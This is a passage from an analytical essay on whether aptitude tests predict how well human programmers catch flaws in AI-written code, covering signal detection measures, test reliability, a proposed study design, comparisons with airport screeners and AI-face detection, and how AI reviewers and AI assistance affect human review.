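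Skill predicted success in the two experiments with planted errors, but not in the experiment with assertions, where the errors were the AI's own. This may well be a coincidence, since there were only three experiments and they differed in many other ways. The assertions also came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which were far weaker than today's coding agents. If newer agents make fewer slips within a line and a larger share of their errors come from misunderstanding the task, knowledge of the system and its users could matter more than these experiments suggest, and general programming skill could matter less.

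## How should a reviewer's ability to catch flaws be measured?

Suppose two of the ten programmers, Maya and Tom, review the same set of AI-written changes. Maya flags 60% of the flawed changes and 10% of the sound ones. Tom flags 80% of the flawed changes and 24.5% of the sound ones. The two are about equally good at telling flawed changes from sound ones, but Tom flags changes more readily. Hit rate alone would make him look like the better reviewer because it doesn't count the sound changes he flags, and he sends back far more good code than Maya does.

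### Separating skill from suspicion

Psychologists handle this problem with signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each code change raises some doubt in the reviewer's mind, and that the reviewer flags the change when the doubt passes a threshold. Flawed changes raise more doubt on average than sound ones, but some flawed code looks fine and some sound code looks odd. A reviewer who lowers the threshold therefore catches more flaws but also raises more false alarms. To catch more flaws without more false alarms, the reviewer has to get better at telling flawed changes from sound ones.

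This ability is called sensitivity, and its usual measure is *d*′ ("d-prime"):

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Maya's *d*′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or 1.53, and Tom's is 0.84 − (−0.69), also 1.53. Shown one flawed and one sound change side by side, either reviewer would pick out the flawed one about 86% of the time. A reviewer with a *d*′ of 0 would pick it out half the time.

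A second measure, *c*, describes the threshold:

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

A *c* of 0 is neutral, and a positive *c* means the reviewer is reluctant to flag. Maya's *c* is 0.51 and Tom's is −0.08.

In a study by Kaufman and colleagues, 86 programmers judged AI-written assertions. As a group, they had a *d*′ of only about 0.6, which means they would pick out the incorrect assertion about two-thirds of the time if shown it next to a correct one.

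*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives examples of why it matters to distinguish sensitivity from the threshold for flagging. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, usually because they become more reluctant to flag, so trying to restore their sensitivity would not help. Radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find that they classified the same X-rays differently. This was partly because their thresholds differed.

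The same could happen with aptitude tests. If programmers with high scores had more hits and more false alarms, the test might only be identifying people who flag readily. The employer could get the same result by telling everyone to flag more.

The sensitivity measure *d*′ is independent of a reviewer's threshold only if the reviewer's doubt follows a bell curve for both flawed and sound changes, with the same spread. Researchers can't check this from yes-or-no verdicts, but they can from ratings, so they should ask reviewers how sure they are on a scale of, say, 1 to 6. The formula also fails when a reviewer catches every flaw, because *z*(100%) is infinite. A common solution is to add half a hit and one flawed item, so that five catches out of five count as 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

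*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) calculates how well each participant could tell AI teammates from human ones, then correlates the result with personality and knowledge of AI. Researchers could similarly calculate how well each reviewer tells flawed code from sound code, then correlate the result with aptitude scores.

### How many flags are real

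The value of a flag also depends on the base rate, the share of changes that are flawed. Suppose one change in twenty is flawed, and Maya and Tom each review 1,000 changes.

| Reviewer | Flawed changes caught (of 50) | Sound changes flagged (of 950) | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Tom | 40 | 233 | 15% |

Three out of four of Maya's flags are false alarms, even though she flags only one in ten sound changes. Tom catches ten more flaws than she does but raises 138 more false alarms.

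Whether that price is worth paying depends on what each mistake costs. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, give the standard formula for the best threshold. In simplified form, it is:

best threshold = (share sound / share flawed) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

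The threshold here is a ratio, so a value of 2 means flagging a change once the reviewer's level of doubt is twice as likely to come from a flawed change as from a sound one. Their hit and false-alarm rates put Maya's threshold at about 2.2 and Tom's at about 0.9. If one change in twenty is flawed, Maya's threshold is right when a missed flaw costs the employer about 9 times as much as a false alarm, and Tom's is right when it costs about 21 times as much. A missed flaw in the invoicing code loses money on every order, so the employer might well prefer Tom's threshold there.

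When flaws are rare, even a reviewer who catches nearly all of them can reject more correct programs than flawed ones. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six AI models on short programs. When the models had to explain and fix what they rejected, they caught about 99% of the flawed programs and rejected 5.9% of the correct ones. At those rates, if one program in twenty were flawed, more than half of the programs they rejected would be correct.

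The base rate can also change how people search. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) reports that when targets in images are rare, people typically miss a larger share of them, raise fewer false alarms, and seem to give up sooner. If code reviewers behave the same way, an experiment in which half the changes are flawed will overstate the share of flaws they catch at work.

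### Why a few defects are not enough

A measure can't usefully compare people if each person's score is mostly luck. In the silent-defect experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 35 people had a result for both of their silent defects, and the correlation between catching one and catching the other was only about .11. This is a rough estimate of the reliability of a score based on a single defect, and with so few people the true figure could easily be zero or .4.

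Adding defects makes the score more reliable because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a test with *k* similar items, where *ρ* is the reliability of one item:

reliability = *kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

If a test with one defect has a reliability of .10, a test with two has a reliability of .18 (.2 / 1.1), and a test with ten has a reliability of .53 (1 / 1.9). Reaching .80, the usual minimum for high-stakes medical exams, would require 36 defects.

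Low reliability shrinks any correlation with aptitude. Running the correction for unreliable ratings backward shows what a study would find:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of aptitude test × reliability of detection score)

The table uses this formula to estimate how many people a study needs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (80% power). The reliabilities, .90 for the aptitude test and .10 for a single defect, are illustrative. So is the true correlation of .40, which is twice the earlier estimate for a mixed set of defects. The last column uses that earlier estimate, .20, instead.

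| Defects per person | Reliability of detection score | Observed correlation if the true one is .40 | People needed | People needed if the true one is .20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .18 | .16 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 10 | .53 | .28 | 100 | 410 |
| 20 | .69 | .32 | 77 | 310 |
| 36 | .80 | .34 | 66 | 270 |

A study in which 36 people each look for two defects would detect a true correlation of .40 only about 15% of the time. So if such a study finds no link between a trait and the ability to catch defects, that is very weak evidence that no link exists.

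Positive results from small studies need caution too. Dissanayake and colleagues found a correlation of .34 between self-rated Python skill and the number of silent defects fixed. If the reliability of the two-defect score was about .20, the true correlation would have to be about .76. A single self-rating is unlikely to predict performance that well, so chance probably inflated the .34.

None of this undermines the experiment's main finding, that people miss many silent defects. An experiment can measure an average well but individuals badly. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) describes this as a common problem with well-established psychological tasks. *Reliability and statistical power* gives the example of the Stroop task, in which people name the color of the ink a word is printed in. Blue ink is harder to name when the word is "red". Even a small study can demonstrate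 this, but the people who struggle most the first time they take the test are often not the ones who struggle most the second time.

A good experiment on oversight may be a poor test of individual reviewers. Only one of 12 people noticed that the agent's code merged back-to-back classes. That is alarming evidence about whether review works, but it does little to rank the other 11. To rank reviewers, researchers need defects that some of them catch and others miss.

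### Why results vary from task to task

A person's score on a practical exam can depend heavily on which tasks it includes. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) analyzed hands-on tests in which 26 Navy machinist's mates did 11 tasks in a ship's engine room and 150 Marine riflemen did 35 tasks. More than half of the variation in scores (60% in the Navy and 55% in the Marines) came from different people doing well on different tasks. The two examiners who scored each performance gave nearly the same scores. To reach a reliability of about .80, the Navy test would need 17 tasks and the Marine test 35.

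Doctors show the same pattern. *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine* (Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues, 2024) examined 296 attempts at an exam in which each candidate assesses two real patients. Examiners' scores for the same case correlated .91, though the examiners discussed each performance before settling their scores. Candidates' scores on the two cases correlated only .30. The exam's reliability was .42, and it would need 11 cases to exceed .80.

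Hoffman and colleagues explain that clinical reasoning depends on what a doctor has seen before. This probably applies to code review too. A programmer who once spent a week tracking down a refund bug will think to test refunds but may never think to test two back-to-back classes.

Scores also depend on the day of the test. In one of the school studies that Shavelson and colleagues describe, 26 students did two science tasks in May and again in October. The largest share of the variation in scores, 59%, came from students doing better on one task in May and on the other in October. A reviewer's score from a single afternoon may mislead for the same reason.

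It is less clear whether a test should use many changes or fewer changes with several defects each. *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students* reports on an exam in which differences between cases accounted for at most about 2% of the variation. Most of the variation came from individual items within cases, so adding items to each case could make that exam more reliable. But defects in the same change are not fully independent, because a reviewer who misunderstands the code may miss them all. For code review, many changes with one defect each seem safer.

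### The missing study

A study that could answer the title question would be large but not especially complicated. It might have 400 professional programmers from many employers, including some with low aptitude scores, because a group of only strong reasoners would hide any effect of reasoning ability. They would take a supervised aptitude test, so that nobody could ask an AI system for the answers, and a thorough test of programming skill in which they write and repair code.

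Each person would then review the same 60 AI-written changes, 20 flawed and 40 sound, in random order. Using the same changes prevents anyone from scoring higher because they were given easier defects. It also removes a source of error that Peh and colleagues identify in tests with a live AI system, which may give candidates different answers to the same request.

Researchers should seed some of the flaws, so that they can control the types and include enough delocalized ones like the double discount. They should also use flaws the AI made itself, taken from changes that passed review and later caused trouble. Reviewers may find the two kinds in different ways, and employers care mainly about the AI's own flaws, so researchers should report the results for each kind separately.

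The code changes used as sound examples need to be checked as carefully as the flawed ones. Farrag audited the programs in an earlier study of AI reviewers and found that the checks for one set had never run. Further tests exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit. AI reviewers appeared to reject 20.3% of correct programs under the original labels, but only 5.9% under the corrected labels.

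*More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) found something similar with AI reviewers of software patches. In 24 of 27 rejections of supposedly correct patches, the reviewer had identified a real defect, usually one that was also in the project's official fix. So when a participant flags a supposedly sound change, someone who does not know the participant's test scores should check the complaint before counting it as a false alarm.

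The same paper shows why researchers should score comments as well as verdicts. One AI model accepted 28 wrong patches, but it had named the defect in its reviews of 16 of them. A human reviewer who notices a flaw but still approves the change has a different problem from one who never notices it.

The researchers must also decide whether participants may use AI. They would at work, but if AI can find the flaw alone, the score reflects the AI's ability instead of the person's. Peh and colleagues calculate that if copying the AI's answer succeeds half the time, a task of medium difficulty for the person provides only a third of the usual information about them, so the test needs three times as many tasks. A sensible solution is to run an AI reviewer on every change first, leave out the flaws it finds, and show its comments to all participants. Farrag's AI reviewers missed few planted defects,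 so this would probably exclude many of the simple ones.

Time limits should match those at work, perhaps ten minutes for a change of ordinary size. Without a limit, a weaker reviewer could compensate by taking three times as long, which an employer with a backlog could not allow. At ten minutes each, 60 changes take ten hours per person, or 4,000 hours for the whole group, which may be one reason nobody has done this. Participants should spread the work over several days, because Kaufman and colleagues found in a pilot study that programmers began to lose attention after ten assertions. They should get no feedback until the end, because learning that they missed something may make them more suspicious.

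The study could not easily reproduce a realistic base rate of flaws. If one change in twenty were flawed, each person would have to review 400 changes to encounter 20 flaws. The researchers could instead have some participants review a longer series with few flaws, and check whether high scorers still do better when flaws are rare.

Finally, the researchers should publish their analysis plan before collecting data. With several types of defect, two tests and many ways to score a review, some correlation will look strong by chance. Kaufman and colleagues registered their hypotheses about comments in advance, but their finding that experience did not predict accuracy came from an exploratory analysis. The plan for the missing study should name one main result, such as the correlation between aptitude and *d*′ for the AI's own defects after accounting for programming skill.

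### Which result would count for or against the tests

A positive correlation between aptitude and *d*′ would not be enough to justify using aptitude tests, because a programming test might already provide the same predictive information. Suppose programming skill correlates .40 with both *d*′ and aptitude. If aptitude helps only through skill, it should correlate .16 (.40 × .40) with *d*′, and adding an aptitude test to a programming test would not improve the prediction.

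If the correlation between aptitude and detection were .20 instead, adding the aptitude test would raise the combined correlation from .400 to .402. If it were .30, the combined correlation would rise to .43. With the programming test alone, the best scorer among ten programmers would be expected to perform at the 73rd percentile, and in the .30 case adding the aptitude test would raise that by only one or two percentile points. A study of 400 people with 20 defects each would have about an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, but few employers would care about it.

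The researchers should therefore decide in advance how large a gain would matter. If they choose a gain of five percentile points, from the 73rd to the 78th, the combined correlation would have to reach .50, which would require aptitude to correlate about .43 with detection. A result like this, for the AI's own defects and without extra false alarms, would be strong evidence for using aptitude tests alongside programming tests. An estimate of .20, with a margin of error of about .12 either way, would rule out a gain that large and count against using them. An estimate of .35 with the same margin would leave the question open.

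These figures depend heavily on how well programming skill predicts detection, which is still uncertain from the experiments on AI-written code. If skill correlated only .20 with detection and aptitude .30, adding the aptitude test would raise the correlation with detection from .20 for skill alone to .31 for both together. The best scorer's expected performance would rise from the 62nd percentile to the 68th. That improvement would be useful, especially to an employer that already has the scores.

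The quality of the programming test matters for the same reason. A short or crude test will miss part of each person's skill, and the aptitude test may seem to improve the prediction only because it measures some of what the programming test missed. An aptitude test that adds nothing to a programming test could still be useful to an employer that doesn't have one.

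## Where does the comparison with hiring fail?

Nobody has run that study on code reviewers, but researchers have run similar ones on airport security screeners, who search X-ray images of luggage for weapons. Like code reviewers, screeners mostly see harmless items and have to notice the rare exception. Studies of screeners, of people reading chest X-rays and of people trying to spot AI-made content all measure detection directly, so they are a closer guide to oversight than studies of ordinary jobs. In these studies, tests that resemble the task mostly predict detection better than tests of general reasoning do, though AI-written text may be an exception.

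### Airport screeners

In *Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening* (2006), Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger evaluate the X-Ray Object Recognition Test, which airports can give to applicants with no experience. The test shows 256 black-and-white images of bags for four seconds each, and half the bags contain a gun or a knife. Some weapons lie at an odd angle, under other objects or in a crowded bag. Nearly everyone knows what a gun looks like, so the test mainly measures how well people pick out shapes.

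To measure performance at work, the researchers used software that inserts pictures of threats, the screeners' equivalent of seeded defects, into the X-rays of real passengers' bags. Over 17 months, the test scores of 86 screeners correlated .41 with their detection of the inserted threats, adjusted for false alarms. That is high for a measure of everyday work. A second test, which covers all kinds of prohibited items and depends more on knowledge, correlated .54. But both tests consist of X-ray images, so they are closer to work samples than to aptitude tests.

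Hardmeier and colleagues also compared 101 screeners hired with the help of the object recognition test with 453 hired without it. After about a year in the job, those hired with the test recognized prohibited items better than the others, who averaged almost ten years of experience. The advantage remained after adjusting for age and experience. But nobody assigned applicants to the two hiring procedures at random, so other changes in recruitment or training could explain part of it. Independent confirmation is also desirable because CASRA (2019), the center whose experts designed the test, markets it to employers.

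A later study, *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* (Hättenschwiler, Merks and colleagues, 2019), gave 128 students and 112 working screeners a similar X-ray task and Raven's matrices, a standard test of general reasoning in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on Raven's matrices had a correlation with detection of .28 among students and .25 among screeners. Tests of visual processing, such as finding a shape against a cluttered background, correlated more strongly, at .40 and .39. By the formula for combining two tests, adding Raven's matrices to the visual tests would raise the correlation only from .40 to .42 among students and would leave it at .39 among screeners.

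The screeners were also far better at the task than the students, with an average sensitivity of 2.6 compared with 1.6, even though they scored lower on Raven's matrices. Choosing the best reasoner from ten random students would raise expected sensitivity by only about 0.13. Hiring may explain some of the screeners' lead, because many European airports give applicants visual tests. Training and practice probably explain much of the rest.

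Screening also takes sustained attention, and airports commonly limit screeners to about 20 minutes at a time at the X-ray machine. A short test can't show directly who still looks carefully at the end of a shift. The correlation of .41 is reassuring because it comes from 17 months of ordinary shifts, but we can't tell from it whether the best screeners had better attention or were just better at recognizing shapes. Among programmers, Piantadosi and colleagues found no link between attention and fixing bugs, though the tasks lasted only 30 minutes.

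### Chest X-rays, AI-written text and AI-made faces

Sunday, Donnelly and Gauthier (2018), in *Both fluid intelligence and visual object recognition ability relate to nodule detection*, tested radiologists and other people on finding lung nodules, small abnormal spots that can be a sign of cancer. Experience in radiology explained about half of the variation in scores. Fluid intelligence and object recognition, the ability to tell similar-looking objects apart, together explained another 15%. Among people with equal experience, that is a combined correlation of about .55, much higher than any in the studies of code. A reasoning test alone would predict scores less well than the two abilities together, perhaps much less.

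Reasoning seems to matter for recognizing AI-written text. Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024), in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, asked people whether a human or an AI had written various short texts. Fluid intelligence strongly predicted who could tell, but empathy and executive functioning, which includes control over attention and impulses, did not. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, list the 2024 study's 203 participants as 57% accurate on news and 78% on social media comments.

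Wang and colleagues ran their own test of how well 19 people who study or work with language models could tell AI text from human text. They averaged 87.6% on text from newer models. Most of them saw a human text and an AI text side by side, which is easier than judging one text alone, but their familiarity with AI writing probably helped too.

The results are very different for detecting AI-generated faces. In one study of 250 people in *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, object recognition predicted success with a standardized coefficient of .40, compared with −.01 for general intelligence. According to Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* (2026), experience with AI and skill at recognizing faces did not predict success either. The link with object recognition may not be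 solid, though. In the paper's other study, the link was .49 among attentive participants but .17 in a sample that included 32 people who had failed attention checks.

The table compares the two kinds of test where there are figures for them. The last row gives standardized coefficients instead of correlations.

| Detection task | People | General reasoning or intelligence | Test closer to the task |
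|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons in X-ray images | 128 students | .28 | .40 (visual processing) |
| Weapons in X-ray images | 112 screeners | .25 | .39 (visual processing) |
| Threats inserted during work | 86 screeners | not tested | .41 (X-ray object recognition) |
| AI-made faces | 250 people | −.01 | .40 (object recognition) |

Code review is surely closer to judging text than to judging faces, since a reviewer has to work out what the code does. But the text study covers only deciding who made something, which is a different task from deciding whether it is wrong. The correlations of .25 and .28 for X-ray images fit the earlier estimates of .2 for mixed defects and .3 for delocalized ones. They also suggest that a test made of code would predict better than one made of number series.

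### Rare misses and shared blind spots

An employer who hires slightly better salespeople gains a little from each of them every day. But nearly all of a reviewer's value may come from a handful of code changes, because the harm from one missed flaw can outweigh the benefit of hundreds of correct approvals.

This matters less if disastrous flaws resemble ordinary ones, because a reviewer who catches a larger share of all flaws should then also let fewer disasters through. But the disastrous flaws may be different. Aptitude predicted how well Marine riflemen found their way across country but not how well they threw grenades. A test that predicts who finds wrong signs and swapped inputs could likewise fail to predict who notices that a change exposes customers' records.

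Selecting reviewers by test score also does little to reduce misses. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of flawed changes on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If test scores correlate at .2 with catch rates, the highest scorer among ten programmers would catch about 43% on average, so 57 of every 100 flawed changes would still get through. Adding a second reviewer of average ability would cut the misses to 34, if the two reviewers' misses were independent.

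Reviewers' misses are usually not independent, because some defects are hard for everyone. In the silent-defect experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed about 60% of the defects, but the share ranged from 25% for the forgotten refunds to 92% for the back-to-back classes. At those rates, two randomly chosen people would both miss 41% of the defects, compared with 37% if all six had been equally hard. Ten people would all miss about 8%, compared with less than 1% if all had been equally hard. Most of that 8% comes from the back-to-back classes.

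The comparison with hiring fails because a reviewer's value depends on what the other reviewers miss, whereas an employer can usually judge each salesperson separately. A reviewer with an average hit rate who thinks to check back-to-back classes may add more than another strong reviewer who doesn't. A validity coefficient doesn't measure this because it is calculated from each person's individual performance.

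Choosing every reviewer by the same test might make the problem worse if people who reason alike also overlook the same things. Nobody seems to have tested whether programmers with similar aptitude scores miss similar defects, and two high scorers may well have worked on different systems and learned to look for different defects.

### The AI keeps changing

Checking the X-ray test against real work took 17 months of data. A coding agent may be replaced several times in that period, each time by one with its own typical errors, so a test could be out of date before anyone finishes validating it.

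AI-made faces show how this can happen. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at UNSW Sydney and the Australian National University with 125 participants. They were confident that they could spot fakes, but faces made by the most advanced generators are no longer easy to detect. PC Gamer's *New research suggests folks are relying on outdated visual cues* adds that some people may still be looking for distorted teeth and glasses that merge into the face, flaws the latest generators no longer produce. Obvious errors disappear first, and the ones that remain look plausible. Something similar should happen with code as automated tests and AI reviewers remove the obvious bugs.

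An aptitude test may stay useful longer than a work sample as AI systems change. A work sample built from last year's AI bugs becomes outdated when the system that wrote them does, but a number series doesn't depend on any AI system. Gauthier's *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent* provides some support from two studies with 68 and 101 people. Object recognition ability also predicted who could identify faces made by a newer generator, ChatGPT-4o. This durability is probably the best argument for using a general test in oversight at all.

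But a test can become less predictive while staying usable. Reasoning and memory could matter more than they do now if the remaining flaws are mostly like the double discount. If most of them come from misunderstanding what the customer wanted, knowledge of the business could matter more and reasoning less. Nobody has measured which of these is happening.

### When the work is beyond every reviewer

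If flaws in AI-written code become hard enough to spot, differences in reviewers' ability will stop mattering. Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces* reports an experiment in which even "super recognizers", people with an exceptional ability to recognize faces, did no better than chance at spotting AI-made ones. People with typical ability did worse than chance. When everyone is guessing, scores differ only by luck, which no aptitude test can predict. Five minutes of training on common errors in AI images helped both groups considerably.

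In the Australian experiment, super recognizers did beat other people, but only slightly. Together, the two results suggest that whether ability matters depends on which faces people see, and that researchers may find an effect one year and not the next.

Code reviewers do not seem to have reached this point, since participants in the silent-defect experiment fixed a fair share of the defects. But those defects were in short functions, and all ten of the employer's programmers might be unable to review a change of several thousand lines to an unfamiliar system. A hiring test would still rank the ten, and the ranking would not show that none of them could do the job.

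A reviewer who can't follow a change can still prevent harm by refusing to approve it until the author splits it up or explains it. So oversight can work even when nobody could find the flaw unaided. But this requires reviewers to notice that they haven't understood the change, and in the experiments on AI-written code, they were often confident when they had missed a flaw.

### Reviewers who use AI

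The person taking a hiring test works alone, but a reviewer today can ask an AI system to explain a change, write extra tests or look for bugs. An aptitude test would then need to predict who reviews well with AI, and they may not be the same people who do well alone.

Riedl and Weidmann's *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) analyzed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI model. People got 55.5% right alone. Working with GPT-4o, which scored 71% by itself, raised their performance by an estimated 24 percentage points. A weaker model that scored 39% by itself still added 16 points, so people were not just copying its answers.

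Riedl and Weidmann then estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. The correlation between them was .34 (95% interval .15 to .54). It was .64 among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three. The higher figure deserves more weight because six questions measure the ability to work alone better, but even at .64 many people would change places in the ranking once they had AI. Being better at working alone still helped people who were using AI, but only about half as much as it helped them without it.

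This could make an aptitude test considerably less predictive. Suppose aptitude correlates .2 to .3 with finding defects alone, and helps people find defects with AI only through that ability. Multiplying .2 by .34 and .3 by .64 gives a correlation of about .07 to .19 with finding defects with AI. These figures are rough because answering a physics question differs from checking somebody else's code, and because reasoning might also help people use AI well.

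Riedl and Weidmann had AI models score each person's prompts for signs that the person considered what the AI knew and needed to be told. People with higher scores did better with AI but not clearly better when working alone. Someone who simply writes clear requests might also score high, so this does not prove that understanding what the AI knew caused the better results.

Their second dataset is closer to code review at many firms now, where a human reads an automated reviewer's verdict. In it, 1,621 people judged the sentiment of texts or solved logic problems, either alone or with advice and explanations from an AI that they could not question. On every item the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people working alone. People also differed in how readily they deferred to the AI, in some tasks nearly as much as in judgment. A deferential reviewer would therefore seem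 more skilled when working with an accurate AI than with a poor one, even if their skill had not changed.

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) tested who gains from AI by having 179 students, mostly engineers, spend three days studying how language models work. They randomly assigned the students to use either ChatGPT or only other resources. The ChatGPT group scored 56% on the final exam and the other group scored 48%. Students who were better at writing prompts and at filtering and checking the answers gained significantly more from ChatGPT, but students with high grades or more prior knowledge did not.

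That result is only indirect evidence about oversight, because the outcome was an exam on what students had learned. The paper also describes its measure of skill with AI inconsistently, as a self-assessment in one place and as inferred from behavior in another. Grades are also only a rough measure of aptitude. Finally, strong students could gain no more than weak ones and still get the best results, which are what an employer choosing a reviewer cares about.

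### What people add to an AI reviewer

A human who reviews code after an AI reviewer needs to catch the flaws the AI missed. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All the changes had passed their original tests, but stricter tests and further checks showed that 55 were wrong. The best setting accepted 45% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% of the correct ones. If one in six incoming changes were wrong, about 9% of the changes accepted at that setting would be wrong. The lead author's firm makes a tool that includes AI review, though these results are not very favorable to such tools.

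Many of the misses are open to dispute. An AI model compared each stricter test with the original request and judged that the request clearly required the tested behavior in only 6 of the 55 cases and did not require it in 32. The AI reviewer may therefore have been right to accept some of those changes. This suggests that people still need to decide what the software should do when the request leaves it open.

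The strongest model had apparently seen many of the official Django fixes in training. Its reviews that relied on those memories accepted 71% of the wrong changes, compared with 46% for its other reviews. The gap may exist only because the remembered cases were harder. Still, a human who has never seen the official fix has to judge the change on its merits, and so might notice something the AI misses.

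*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) reports much worse results for AI reviewers, but they concern agent instruction files rather than program code. These files give coding agents instructions in ordinary language, such as which commands to run in a project. Three AI reviewers each raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised, and together they raised 6.9%. The human reviewers mostly pointed out missing information, factual errors and rules that should not exist, and automated tests cannot settle most such questions.

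Yang and colleagues cite far better results for program code. In one benchmark, single AI tools recovered 20% to 32% of the expected comments, and in another the best tool scored above 70%. Their own benchmark also counts only concerns that a human raised, so an AI reviewer gets no credit for finding a real problem that every human overlooked. The figures show that people add a lot on these files, but not that people are better reviewers overall.

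AI reviewers can share blind spots too. In one case, the tools from OpenAI and Anthropic gave an author the same wrong correction to a version number that was already right. A second AI reviewer from another company is not always an independent check, though the three tools mostly flagged different issues.

Interviews with junior developers suggest a similar division of labor. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), 12 of 13 developers said they no longer ask senior colleagues about syntax or how to implement something, because AI answers those questions. They still ask about business rules, the project's conventions and the design of the whole system. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) concludes from a survey of 331 Microsoft developers that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work.

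If people mainly contribute knowledge of the project, that knowledge should be a better basis for choosing reviewers than general reasoning. Aptitude tests exclude such knowledge by design. They may still predict who will learn the project fastest, which would help an employer choosing among newcomers.

### Skills that fade

Hiring research usually assumes that people get better with practice, or at least no worse. Working with AI may undermine that assumption. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized experiment with 52 software developers, summarized in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), and found that those who used AI while learning did worse afterward without it. Those who had handed the coding or debugging to the AI scored lowest, but the groups were small and nobody formally tested the difference between them. Those who delegated may also have been less interested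 in learning to begin with.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment. It reports that developers who delegated code to AI scored 17% lower on comprehension, while those who used AI to ask about concepts scored above 65%. It also describes a ten-week study of 32 undergraduates in which those who relied more on AI gained less skill. It cites research suggesting that people may not notice their own skills declining.

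These studies concern people learning something new. They do not show that a programmer with ten years of experience forgets how to read code after a year of approving an agent's work, although that is an obvious risk. If it happens, a general reasoning score from the day of hiring should remain fairly accurate, but a programming score from the same day might not, and the ranking of the ten programmers could change depending on how each uses AI.

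Habits might matter more than either score. In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, one developer had a rule never to use a function without understanding the reason for it, and another made a point of understanding why things work. The first had one year of experience and the second had four months, so the habit did not come with seniority. An aptitude test does not measure whether someone will keep to such a rule on a busy day.

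### Where the comparison holds

Hiring research has three findings that should carry over to oversight. The first is that aptitude tests predict performance better in complex work. Review should become more complex as the simple errors disappear, so the tests should predict performance better, but only as long as the remaining flaws don't become too hard for everyone to catch.

Aptitude also matters most when the work is new. In the military data, it predicted hands-on performance best in the first year of service. A programmer who has spent years on the same code can often rely on memory. But when agents write most of the changes, even a senior programmer keeps having to review code that no colleague wrote, and every new AI system brings errors that nobody has seen before. Reasoning ability could therefore remain useful to reviewers for longer than it does in a job where the work changes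 little.

Aptitude tests predict grades in training better than they predict supervisors' ratings, so an employer that expects to retrain its reviewers every few months has a reason to value people who learn quickly.

Learning to spot errors depends on finding out about them, however. Smithson, Eichbaum and Gauthier (2023), in *Object recognition ability predicts category learning with medical images*, taught people with no medical training to identify cancerous blood cells. Some were told after each of 60 answers whether they were right, and in that group object recognition ability correlated .26 with accuracy. Others got this feedback on only the first ten answers, and the correlation was .11, too small to distinguish from zero. In an earlier study with the same limited feedback, it was .03. These studies tested a visual ability, but reasoning may work the same way, since even a quick learner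 needs feedback. Airport screeners get feedback on each threat the software inserts, but code reviewers often don't find out about the errors in what they review.

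## What does the evidence imply for choosing people to oversee AI?

The employer with ten programmers would probably catch a few more flaws by having the people with the highest aptitude scores review the code. Telling reviewers what to look for, or having a second person read the riskiest changes, would probably help more. Choosing reviewers by a test of code review itself also looks better than using aptitude scores, though such a test takes more work to set up.

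### How much selection could gain

Assume that reviewers catch 40% of flawed changes on average, and that their catch rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The 15 is a guess, but it fits the earlier rough estimate that a score based on a single defect has a reliability of .10. (If 40% of attempts succeed, the variance of one result is .40 × .60, or .24, and .15² is about a tenth of that.) The expected gain from selection is then:

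gain = validity × average test score of the people chosen × standard deviation of catch rates

The top quarter of a large group scores an average of 1.27 standard deviations above the mean on the test, and so do the best two of ten people. With a validity of .30, their catch rate should be .38 standard deviations above average (.30 × 1.27). That is 5.7 percentage points higher, or about 46% instead of 40%. With a validity of .20, the earlier estimate for a mixed set of defects, they would catch about 44%.

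Employers gain more from the test when they can hire a smaller share of applicants. In a large pool, the top 5% score an average of 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to a gain of about 9 points if the test's validity is .30.

If the scores are already on file, the employer pays nothing for testing, but two people now do all the reviewing. At ten minutes each, 1,000 changes take 167 hours to review. That is 17 hours per person for ten people and 83 for two, who then have less time to write code or supervise agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's actions stop checking them closely, and recommends that employers rotate overseers. Rotating the work among the five highest scorers would shrink the gain to about 3 points.

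### What a second reviewer adds

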